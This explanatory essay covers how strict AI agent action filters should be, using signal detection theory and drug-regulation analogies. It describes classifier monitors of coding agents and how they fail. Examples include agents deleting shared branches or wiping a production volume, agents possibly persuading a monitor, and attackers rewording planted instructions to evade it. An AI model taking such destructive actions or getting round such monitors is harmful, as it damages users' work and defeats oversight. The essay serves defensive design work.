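# How Cautious Should an AI Action Filter Be? Weighing Blocked Good Actions Against Missed Harms

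## What an action filter does and the two errors it makes

An action filter checks each action an AI agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The companies that make the main AI coding agents now build such filters into their products because agents run commands faster than a person can read them, and a few of those commands do irreversible damage. Every filter makes two kinds of error: it blocks some harmless actions and allows some harmful ones. Making a filter stricter usually reduces the second kind of error but increases the first. Whoever designs or reviews a filter must decide how much useful work to give up to prevent a given amount of damage. The agent's users will push for less caution because they notice every needless interruption. Drug regulators and antitrust courts were debating the same tradeoff long before AI agents existed.

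### Where the filter sits

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings (creating files, using the web, delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight. A language model becomes an agent largely through the tools around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that the combined system can pursue a goal the user states in ordinary language.

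The model only produces output for other software to read. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process. A developer lists the operations the model may request and the form their inputs take. To use one, the model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments, such as a command to run. This request is the proposed action. A separate program reads it, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then makes another request or finishes. The filter acts after the model makes a request and before the program carries it out.

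*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for testing action filters, defines a filter as any layer that permits or refuses a requested call based on the user's task and the agent's earlier steps. The filter needs this context because few commands are obviously harmful by themselves.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Claude Code is its coding agent) describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Programmers keep parallel versions of their code in "branches", some on their own machine and some on a server they share with colleagues. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its filter to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible,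 and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

### Rules, sandboxes, people and classifiers

There are several ways to stop that deletion, and they fail differently.

The crudest filter is a fixed rule that matches the text of a command. Claude Code lets users write rules that deny an action, ask the user about it, or allow it. Anthropic's documentation says the program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. The great strength of these rules is that the program enforces them whatever the model outputs, but they don't take the purpose of a command into account. People usually delete a branch on a server with a form of `git push`, which is also the command for uploading finished work. A rule against everything that begins with `git push` would block both the deletions and the uploads. It would also miss the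 same command written as `git -C . push`.

A sandbox limits what any command can reach once it runs, without evaluating the command itself. OpenAI (2026) describes a sandbox for its coding agent, Codex, that fixes where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network, and which paths stay protected. Without network access, the agent cannot delete anything on a shared server, but it cannot do anything else there either, so users need a way to allow particular actions outside the sandbox.

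One way is to ask the person at the keyboard. Only they know what they meant by "old branches", but their attention is limited. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and reports that over time people stop looking closely at what they approve.

The newest control is a classifier, a second AI model that reads the proposed action and some of the conversation, then decides whether to allow the action. It can detect that a mass deletion on a shared server doesn't match a request to "clean up old branches". Claude Code's auto mode gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Codex, the reviewing model handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that it can still make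 mistakes and offers no deterministic guarantee of security.

Working products combine these controls. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, the user's fixed rules apply first, most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder pass automatically, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in this mode by default, so for many users a model now approves actions that a person used to approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7.

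### Four outcomes and three rates

An action is either harmful or safe, and the filter either allows it or blocks it. For the branch deletion, that gives the following:

| | Filter allows | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** (the user did mean the shared branches, and nobody needs them) | Useful work goes ahead | **False block**: the user has to step in and repeat the request |
| **Harmful** (the user meant only local branches) | **Missed harm**: colleagues lose work | The branches survive |

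The command is identical in both rows, but the user's intention differs. Neither the command nor the words "clean up old branches" show which intention the user had. A filter can therefore make errors because evidence is missing, not only because its judgement is poor.

Missed harms can be very large. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, cites a registry report of a coding agent that destroyed a production volume and every backup of it in nine seconds. False blocks are mostly small and there are many more chances to make them, which is why counting errors is not enough and rates are necessary:

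- **False-block rate** = safe actions the filter blocks ÷ all safe actions
- **Miss rate** = harmful actions the filter allows ÷ all harmful actions
- **Base rate** = harmful actions ÷ all proposed actions

The base rate describes the agent and its work, but it affects what share of the filter's blocks are mistakes. Suppose a filter has a false-block rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, and an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The filter stops 80 harmful actions and 99 safe ones, so slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes. Now suppose another agent proposes only 10 harmful actions in 10,000. The same filter stops 8 harmful actions and about 100 safe ones. Its two error rates are the same, but about twelve in thirteen of its blocks are now wrong, and a user may reasonably conclude that the filter is broken.

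Published approval rates for the same system can differ depending on which actions they count. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewing model approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it, and that 99.93% of all actions go ahead. The second figure is higher because its denominator includes the thousands of sandboxed actions that nobody reviewed. Neither figure directly gives a false-block rate, because both denominators mix safe actions with harmful ones and some of the denials were presumably correct.

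A filter's false-block rate also depends on whether it is counted per rule check or per action. The per-action rate is more useful because it reflects the interruptions a user experiences. Beno tested classifiers that score each action of a coding agent against 23 separate rules, any one of which can interrupt it. With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev 1.14 raised a false alarm on only 2.49% of the rule checks that should have come back clean, but it interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions, or 30.6%. If the false alarms had been independent, it would have interrupted about 44% (1 − 0.9751²³), so they probably cluster on the same commands. Extra rules also help catch harm, because a harmful action with several hazards escapes only if the filter misses all of them.

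### Blocking when in doubt

A conservative filter is one that blocks when the evidence leaves it unclear whether an action is safe. Most classifiers produce something like a score for suspicion, and the threshold is the level at which blocking starts; a conservative filter has a low one. (There is a formula for where to put it, which depends on the base rate and on what each error costs.)

Anthropic calls its classifier deliberately conservative. The user's instructions determine what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Under Anthropic's published default block list, the classifier also blocks a recursive delete whose target is a variable that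 the visible conversation never defines, because it cannot determine what the command would erase. The block clears once the agent writes out the actual path. If a server reviews the action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies it.

This caution causes predictable false blocks. The classifier treats a company's other code repositories as external until someone lists them as trusted, and Anthropic names pushing to one's own repositories among the most common false positives.

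Asking the user is a softer response to doubt than blocking the action. The software behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asks for permission instead of running an action automatically when no rule covers a tool or the classifier has low confidence. A user at the screen can approve the action in a second, but if they have left the agent working overnight, the prompt has the same effect as a block.

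### Why neither error can be judged alone

Neither error rate alone shows whether a filter is useful, because either is easy to reduce to zero. A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero. Sharma and colleagues ran both as baselines on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office chores while attackers plant instructions in the files the agents read. The deny-everything baseline admitted none of the 609 attacks, but it blocked at least one necessary call on every one of the 92 tasks. The allow-everything baseline allowed every necessary call on all 92 tasks, but it also admitted all 609 attacks.

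Real filters fall between the extremes, and in the same study one of the stricter filters also refused many legitimate calls. The study measured "leakage", the share of unneeded calls that a filter would permit, with dangerous calls weighted more heavily. This is not quite a miss rate, since it also counts pointless but harmless calls at a low weight. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each piece of data came from, leaked about 9%, while Claude Code's auto mode leaked about 30%. But on a common set of 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, CaMeL refused 102 and auto mode refused between 4 and 8, depending on the run. Lower leakage doesn't always mean more refusals. Permission Assistant, a classifier that predicts what the user would permit, leaked about 8% and refused only 17 of the same calls. Some filters are better than others at telling harmful actions from safe ones. But unless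 a filter gets better at this, moving its threshold reduces one error by increasing the other.

### The same words for opposite errors

Much of the best thinking about this tradeoff comes from medicine and law, but the vocabulary used there can mislead. "Positive" means that a test detected its target, and the target differs between fields.

A coding-agent filter is meant to detect dangerous actions, so a false positive is a safe action that it blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it allows. Antitrust courts can make corresponding errors when they look for violations. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (Wright and Mungan, 2021) defines a type I error, or false positive, as finding that conduct that helps competition is illegal, and a type II error as failing to find liability for conduct that harms competition.

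In a drug trial, a false positive lets something through rather than blocking it, because the trial tests for a benefit. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a type I error as concluding that a drug has an effect when it has none, and the agency wants the chance of a false conclusion in the drug's favour held to about 2.5%. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics*, a 2010 textbook, calls this error a false positive. The FDA calculates that if a useless drug is tested on ten independent measures, and success on any one is enough, the chance of a false positive rises from 2.5% to about 22%. Beno's 23 rules raise the chance of a false positive in the same way, except that extra tests make the action filter too strict and the drug regulator too lenient.

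Misreading the terms can reverse an argument. Wright and Mungan quote the US Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision, which cites the cost of false positives as a reason not to expand liability for monopolists. The court was arguing for less intervention, but a reader who understood "false positives" as the term is used in drug trials would think it was arguing for more.

Drug testing is also a looser analogy for an action filter than antitrust is. A type I error in a trial is a mistaken conclusion that a drug works. This error doesn't by itself get the drug approved, since the FDA weighs other evidence too, and an ineffective drug isn't necessarily harmful. The error still belongs with the missed harms, because a regulator who acts on it approves a drug that should have been stopped.

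| | False block (stops something good) | Missed harm (lets something bad through) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI action filters** | False positive: blocks a safe action | False negative: allows a harmful action |
| **Antitrust** | Type I error, false positive: condemns conduct that helps competition | Type II error, false negative: fails to condemn conduct that harms competition |
| **Drug testing** | Type II error, false negative: fails to detect a real benefit | Type I error, false positive: concludes that a useless drug works |

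## Calculating the threshold from costs and base rates

A designer can calculate where the filter should start blocking if they can estimate how rare harmful actions are and how much worse a missed harm is than a false block. The formula comes from signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no decisions based on ambiguous evidence. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked on ideal signal detectors at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s (Acoustics Today, 2021), and they published the threshold formula with their colleague Fox in 1954. In a 1966 book, David Green and John Swets developed this work into a general theory of how people detect faint sights and sounds.

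### Two overlapping distributions

Harmful actions usually get higher suspicion scores than safe ones, but some safe actions look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the problem with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some cases and misdiagnose some healthy patients.

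The doctor's results depend on discrimination, which is determined by how much the two distributions overlap, and on the threshold, which is where the cutoff sits. When both distributions are normal curves with the same spread, the standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d prime"). Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* defines d′ as the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the distributions are identical, so the score can't help the doctor tell the two groups apart.

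Another way to understand d′ is by how often a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. This happens 92% of the time at d′ = 2 and 99.8% of the time at d′ = 4. Swets and colleagues report the same statistic for medical tests. It was 81% for general radiologists telling malignant from benign lesions on mammograms without computer help, and between 92% and 97% for three HIV blood tests. A filter with d′ = 2 would therefore be respectable by medical standards.

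Changing a filter's threshold changes both error rates but not its discrimination, or how well it separates harmful actions from safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful actions the filter blocks, on the vertical axis, against the share of safe actions it blocks, on the horizontal axis. Each threshold is one operating point on the curve, and a better filter has a higher curve.

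The curve helps a reviewer tell a better filter from one that just blocks more. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold for reading mammograms finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women, while a lenient one finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. If the scores are normally distributed, d′ is 1.68 at the strict threshold and 1.64 at the lenient one. The extra 15 cancers come almost entirely from flagging more women.

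### Deriving the rule

Let p be the base rate of harmful actions, and let R be the cost ratio, so that a false block costs 1 and a missed harm costs R. The filter blocks or allows each action based on a score x.

If it blocks, it makes an error only when the action is safe, so the expected cost is P(safe | x), the probability that an action with this score is safe. If it allows the action, the expected cost is R × P(harmful | x). Blocking is cheaper when

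R × P(harmful | x) > P(safe | x).

The designer doesn't know these probabilities directly, but may know how often harmful and safe actions produce each score. Call the heights of the two curves at x h(x) and s(x). By Bayes' rule, P(harmful | x) is proportional to p × h(x), and P(safe | x) is proportional to (1 − p) × s(x), with the same constant in both. Substituting these and rearranging gives the rule. Block when

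**h(x) / s(x) > (1 − p) / (pR).**

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful action is than a safe one to get this score. In the glaucoma example, it is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about one half at 20. The right side is the threshold, which statisticians usually call β. The 1954 formula has separate terms for the benefit of each correct decision and the cost of each error. R combines them into the total difference that blocking makes when an action is harmful, divided by the total difference that allowing makes when it is safe.

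The same rule is simpler if the classifier outputs an accurate probability of harm: the filter should block whenever that probability exceeds 1 / (1 + R), or about 0.1% for R = 1,000. The formula leaves out the base rate because an accurate probability already accounts for it. If half the examples in the classifier's training data are harmful but almost none of the real traffic is, its probabilities will be inaccurate on real traffic unless someone corrects for the difference.

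When harm is rare, (1 − p) is nearly 1 and the threshold is close to 1 / (pR). If harm becomes ten times rarer and ten times worse, the threshold therefore stays about the same. Landy describes airport baggage screening as a case where rarity and severity conflict. Missing a bomb would be so harmful that screeners have reason to search a bag on slight suspicion, but bombs are so rare that they also have reason to demand strong evidence. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how far moral values should affect the evidence scientists demand, conclude that nobody can set a threshold without base-rate information. Likewise, the severity of a missed harm is a reason to lower an action filter's threshold, but nobody can work out how far to lower it without knowing the base rate.

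### A worked example

With equal-variance normal curves, the position of the best threshold has a formula too. Measured in standard deviations above the average safe action, it is

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

The false-block rate is the share of the safe curve above c, and the miss rate is the share of the harmful curve below it.

Suppose the base rate is 0.001, or 10 harmful actions in every 10,000, and the filter has d′ = 2. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, β is almost exactly 1 and the threshold falls halfway between the two averages, at c = 1. Each error rate is then the share of a normal curve more than one standard deviation to one side of its mean, about 16%.

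If a missed harm is instead 10,000 times as bad as a blocked safe action, β falls to about 0.1 and c to −0.15, so the threshold is below the score of the average safe action. The filter misses only 1.6% of harmful actions, but it blocks 56% of safe ones. With d′ = 4 and the same cost ratio, c is 1.42, and the filter misses 0.5% of harmful actions and blocks about 8% of safe ones.

| Discrimination | Cost ratio | False-block rate | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked, per 10,000 proposed | Total cost, in false blocks |
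|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2 | 1,000 | 16% | 16% | 1,590 | 3,170 |
| d′ = 2 | 10,000 | 56% | 1.6% | 5,600 | 7,170 |
| d′ = 4 | 1,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 227 | 455 |
| d′ = 4 | 10,000 | 8% | 0.5% | 771 | 1,270 |

Nobody would use the filter in the second row. Its threshold is the best available, but its total cost is only 28% below the 9,990 cost of blocking every action. If the designer responded to complaints by returning to the first row's threshold while a missed harm still cost 10,000, the total would rise to about 17,400, and switching the agent off would be better for everyone.

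So a high cost ratio makes a weak filter unusable at any threshold. To lower the false-block rate to 1% at that cost ratio, the filter would need a d′ of about 5.5. The alternative is to change the other inputs, for instance by making deletions reversible so that a missed harm does less damage.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio at which a filter's operating point would be optimal, given its two error rates and the base rate. The hypothetical filter from earlier has a false-block rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, so its d′ is about 3.2. For the agent that proposed 100 harmful actions in 10,000, that operating point is optimal only if a missed harm is about 9 times as bad as a false block. For the agent that proposed 10, a missed harm would have to be about 95 times as bad. Both ratios look far too low if the harm is the loss of a production database, since few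 engineering teams would accept losing one to avoid a hundred interruptions.

Some teams avoid naming a cost ratio by setting the highest false-block rate they will tolerate and catching as much harm as they can within that limit. Swets and colleagues list this among the legitimate goals for a threshold. But the limit still implies a cost ratio, which the team can calculate in the same way and check for plausibility.

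### Why most blocks are wrong when harm is rare

Writing f for the false-block rate and m for the miss rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When the base rate p is tiny, false blocks far outnumber correct ones. With d′ = 2 and a base rate of 0.001, about one block in 190 is correct at a cost ratio of 1,000, and about one in 570 at a cost ratio of 10,000. Raising d′ to 4 at the higher cost ratio raises this only to about one in 80. At this base rate, even a filter that caught every harmful action would need a false-block rate of 0.1% for half its blocks to be correct.

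The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Swets and colleagues describe testing a company's employees for HIV, where about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus. Anyone who tests positive takes a second, more conclusive test. Two positive results raise the odds of infection about fiftyfold, but the odds start at roughly 1 to 330, so only 13% of people who test positive twice are infected, and the rest would be told they have HIV when they don't.

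A threshold can be right even when only a small share of its blocks are correct. In the one-in-190 case, the filter makes 189 false blocks for each harm it prevents. If one such harm is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, preventing it is worth the 189.

### Where people actually set their thresholds

Organisations often keep the same threshold when the costs or the base rate change, as happened with the HIV tests. Manufacturers chose the thresholds without publishing a rationale, and laboratories first used the tests to screen donated blood. The thresholds did not change when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although alarming a healthy person does much more harm than throwing away a clean pint of blood. They also stayed the same across groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio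 threshold should fall from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range.

When people have no agreed threshold, they set very different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them for cracks using ultrasound and 133 did so using electrical currents. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every uncracked specimen. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, have used the 1954 formula since the 1970s.

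People adjust to how often a target appears. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for a target in cluttered images, somewhat like baggage X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

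Some of this adjustment is sensible, since the formula also requires stronger evidence when targets are rare. It becomes a mistake when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms, which ignores the cost ratio. A reviewer with d′ = 2 who did this at a base rate of 0.001 would miss about 87% of harmful actions.

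Researchers have disagreed about how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among pictures of other objects. Ten of them missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 10% to 2%. The other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses are slips by people who have got into a rhythm of answering "no", and doubted that this would affect radiologists, who spend much longer on each image.

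For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital practice's normal workload over nine months. With these included, about 1% of the practice's cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, but they presumably tried at least as hard with what they took to be real patients.

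Feedback can reverse the shift. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether dots on a blue-to-purple scale were blue, then cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while participants without feedback became more willing. d′ barely changed in either case. Someone approving an agent's actions usually finds out about a needless refusal straight away and about a missed harm late or never. This lopsided feedback would plausibly push them further towards approving everything, though the experiment didn't test it.

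In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying unequal rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity's was stronger. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

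In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items from the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. There are also many kinds of harmful agent action, each rarer than harm as a whole, so a person watching for all of them may do worse than the overall base rate suggests.

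### What the formula takes for granted

The formula needs a known cost ratio, and a single R averages over harms that range from the loss of an hour to the loss of a company. A designer can do better by calculating separate thresholds for different kinds of action, such as file edits and deletions on shared servers, each with its own base rate and cost ratio. The formula also treats every false block as equally harmful, although the fiftieth in a day may do more damage than the first if it leads the user to turn the filter off.

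The calculation also assumes a stable base rate. Suppose the designer of the d′ = 2 filter sets R at 10,000 and believes that one action in 1,000 is harmful, when the true figure is one in 10,000. The filter will block 56% of safe actions, whereas the best threshold would block 16%. An error of that size is easy to make, because it takes a long time to observe enough of such rare harms to estimate their rate, and a new model or group of users can change the rate suddenly.

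The normal curves are also a convenient assumption. Swets and colleagues find that real ROC curves usually stay close to the ideal shape, but a filter that must miss almost no harmful actions depends on the far tail of the harmful curve, where there are few examples to check the assumption against.

An attacker who plants instructions for an agent can keep rewording them until the resulting harmful action gets a low score. The scores of harmful actions then move closer to those of safe ones, so the d′ that the designer measured on old attacks overstates how well the filter can separate the two when the attacks are new. The designer can recalculate the threshold for the lower d′, but this helps only until the attacker adapts again.

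## Putting a price on a missed harm relative to a false block

To argue that one error is a certain number of times worse than the other, a designer needs a common unit for both and some evidence of how much harm each does in that unit. The most thorough attempt concerns drug approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked how often the FDA should be willing to approve a useless drug, depending on how bad the disease is. Approving a useless drug is the missed harm here, and rejecting an effective one is the false block, so the FDA's usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is a cap on the miss rate.

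### Pricing both errors from the burden of disease

Montazerhodjat and Lo imagine a trial in which n patients take the drug and another n take a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either causes only side effects or improves patients' responses by one-eighth of a standard deviation. The regulator approves the drug if the trial's score is high enough.

This is the same problem as setting a filter's threshold, except that the regulator can improve discrimination by enrolling more patients. The distance between the two curves, d′, grows with the square root of the number of patients. A trial with 1,027 patients per group has a d′ of about 2.8, and one with 2,414 has a d′ of about 4.3. But a larger trial takes longer, so everyone with the disease has to wait longer for the result.

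The expected cost has one part for useless drugs and one for effective drugs:

**P(useless) × c₁ × (N × miss rate + n) + P(effective) × c₂ × N × (false-block rate + γn)**

N is the number of people with the disease, c₁ is the harm to each person who takes a useless drug, and c₂ is the harm to each person who goes without an effective one. The terms with a lowercase n cover harm during the trial, when n patients take a useless drug or all patients wait for an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug outright. They assume a 50% chance that the drug works, then find the trial size and threshold that minimise the total harm.

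The values of c₁ and c₂ come from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which rates conditions from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia scores 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication scores 0.519. To get c₂ for a disease, Montazerhodjat and Lo add its deaths to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divide by the number of people who had it or died from it. They apply the same formula to the study's figures for "adverse effects of medical treatment" to get c₁, which is 0.07 for every drug.

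| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Cost ratio (c₁ ÷ c₂) | Best miss rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.7 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, rejecting an effective drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, so the best test lets through more than a quarter of useless drugs. For prostate cancer, which already has good treatments, the best test is stricter than the FDA's, which lets through 2.5%. The best test was less strict than the FDA's for 20 of the 25 leading causes of death in the analysis.

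The 2015 working paper gave single figures for the optimum. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the journal version, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 figures, 27.9% and 1.2%, are at or just beyond the ends of those ranges furthest from 2.5%. The 16.6% for cirrhosis is also a 2015 figure.

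Researchers later applied the method to ten late-stage trials at the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a US cancer research group. The best miss rate was between 11.8% and 47.5% for seven of the trials and below 2.5% for the other three, ranging from 0.9% to 2.3%. The highest rate was for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, where the method also gave a sample size of 104 patients instead of the 400 in the actual trial. Prostate cancer trials fell into both groups, with a rate of 20.4% for advanced disease that no longer responds to hormone treatment and 0.9% for one of the early-stage trials. The single 2015 figure for prostate cancer was an average over patients in very different situations.

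### Working backwards from an existing threshold

As with a filter, a regulator's two error rates reveal the cost ratio at which its test would be optimal:

**R = [P(effective) / P(useless)] × exp((a² − b²) / 2)**

Here a and b are the two error rates converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. A miss rate of 2.5% gives a = 1.96, and a false-block rate of 10% gives b = 1.28. At even odds, R is about 3. A regulator who thinks this trial is right must believe that approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting an effective one. With c₁ at 0.07, that ratio would make sense for a disease with a severity of about 0.02. Montazerhodjat and Lo conclude that the current standard suits only mild conditions.

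The ratio depends on the false-block rate as well as the 2.5% limit. With the same limit, a smaller trial with a false-block rate of 20% implies a ratio of 4.8, and a larger one with a rate of 5% implies 1.8. The ratio also depends heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work. Nobody knows that share exactly, and the same test can look too cautious or too lax depending on the value assumed. If only one in five drugs works, the trial with a 10% false-block rate implies a ratio of 0.75, so the regulator must think that rejecting an effective drug is the worse error.

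The test may also not be optimal by anyone's standards. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that the conventional error rates came to clinical trials from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on harms it causes by acting compared with harms it causes by failing to act, partly because it wants to avoid blame. If they are right, the implied ratio partly reflects how much each error harms the agency, and patients might choose a different one.

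So the inferred ratio is most useful for asking the people responsible for the threshold whether they believe one error is three times as bad as the other. If they don't, they should change the threshold or explain what the calculation leaves out. Anyone who has measured an AI filter's two error rates and its base rate can ask its owner the same kind of question.

### How well the drug numbers hold up

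The weakest input is the probability that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo justify a 50% probability by arguing that doctors should be unsure which group in a trial will do better, but they admit that the FDA often knows more than that. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% raises the optimum for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%. The later cancer analysis started from 35%, and lowering this to 20% cut the optimum for brain cancer from 48% to 19%. Quoting these optima to a decimal place is therefore misleading unless the assumed probability is given too.

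The FDA now leaves room for this kind of calculation in its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It keeps 2.5% as the default for conventional trials, but says that trials using Bayesian methods might set their success criteria to minimise expected loss. It tells companies to fix and justify their prior probabilities before the trial, and suggests checking how the design performs under a range of plausible priors. A filter designer could sensibly do the same with the base rate.

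The estimates of harm are crude too. Using 0.07 for every drug treats one that causes nausea the same as one that occasionally destroys the liver. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every useless drug has side effects, which makes the optimum stricter. They make it more lenient by counting the disease's entire burden as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug were a cure, although the drug in their model has only a modest effect. If it removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, their formulas would give an optimum of about 3.6%, which is close to what the FDA already uses.

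The later cancer analysis used more realistic weights and reached an answer similar to the headline result. It assumed that an effective drug extends a late-stage patient's life by 30% and that a useless one shortens it by two months on average. The optimum for late-stage pancreatic cancer was still 26.6%, even with the lower probability that the drug works. The case for a laxer test in the deadliest diseases therefore holds without treating every drug as a cure, but it depends on the weight given to side effects. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the method approved most drugs after minimal testing.

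Burden-of-disease scores average the views of the public, and patients may weigh harms differently. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) based its weights on a survey of how much extra risk of death or complications people with heart failure would accept from an implanted device in return for longer life or better physical function. The best miss rate for a trial with 600 patients per group was 3.2%, and it could fall below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Device makers helped fund the work and employed several of its authors. They would gain from a much looser standard, so it is somewhat reassuring that the results supported only a slightly looser one.

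The weight given to a missed harm relative to a false block also changes with circumstances. In an MIT Sloan article about COVID-19, Lo argued that regulators should worry less about approving useless drugs during an outbreak, when a delay causes more deaths.

One objection to looser approval standards, raised in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), is that they give companies a reason to run more trials of less promising drugs. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and the company knows its drug is useless. With a 2.5% chance of approval, the trial is worth running only if approval would bring in more than $2 billion. With a 27.9% chance, the threshold falls to about $180 million. If enough companies took that gamble to reduce the share of effective candidates from one in two to one in five, Montazerhodjat and Lo's formulas would put the optimal false-approval rate for pancreatic cancer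 drugs at about 7%.

A regulator can allow for this by predicting how companies will respond before setting the threshold. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that privately judges its product's chances and then decides whether to seek approval. The paper finds that the regulator's errors move in a consistent direction on each side of a critical threshold, which makes the best threshold easier to find. It also tests the model on public drug-approval data. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator also decides how widely a company may market its treatment. A bluffing company would gain less if the regulator gave only narrow approval on weak evidence.

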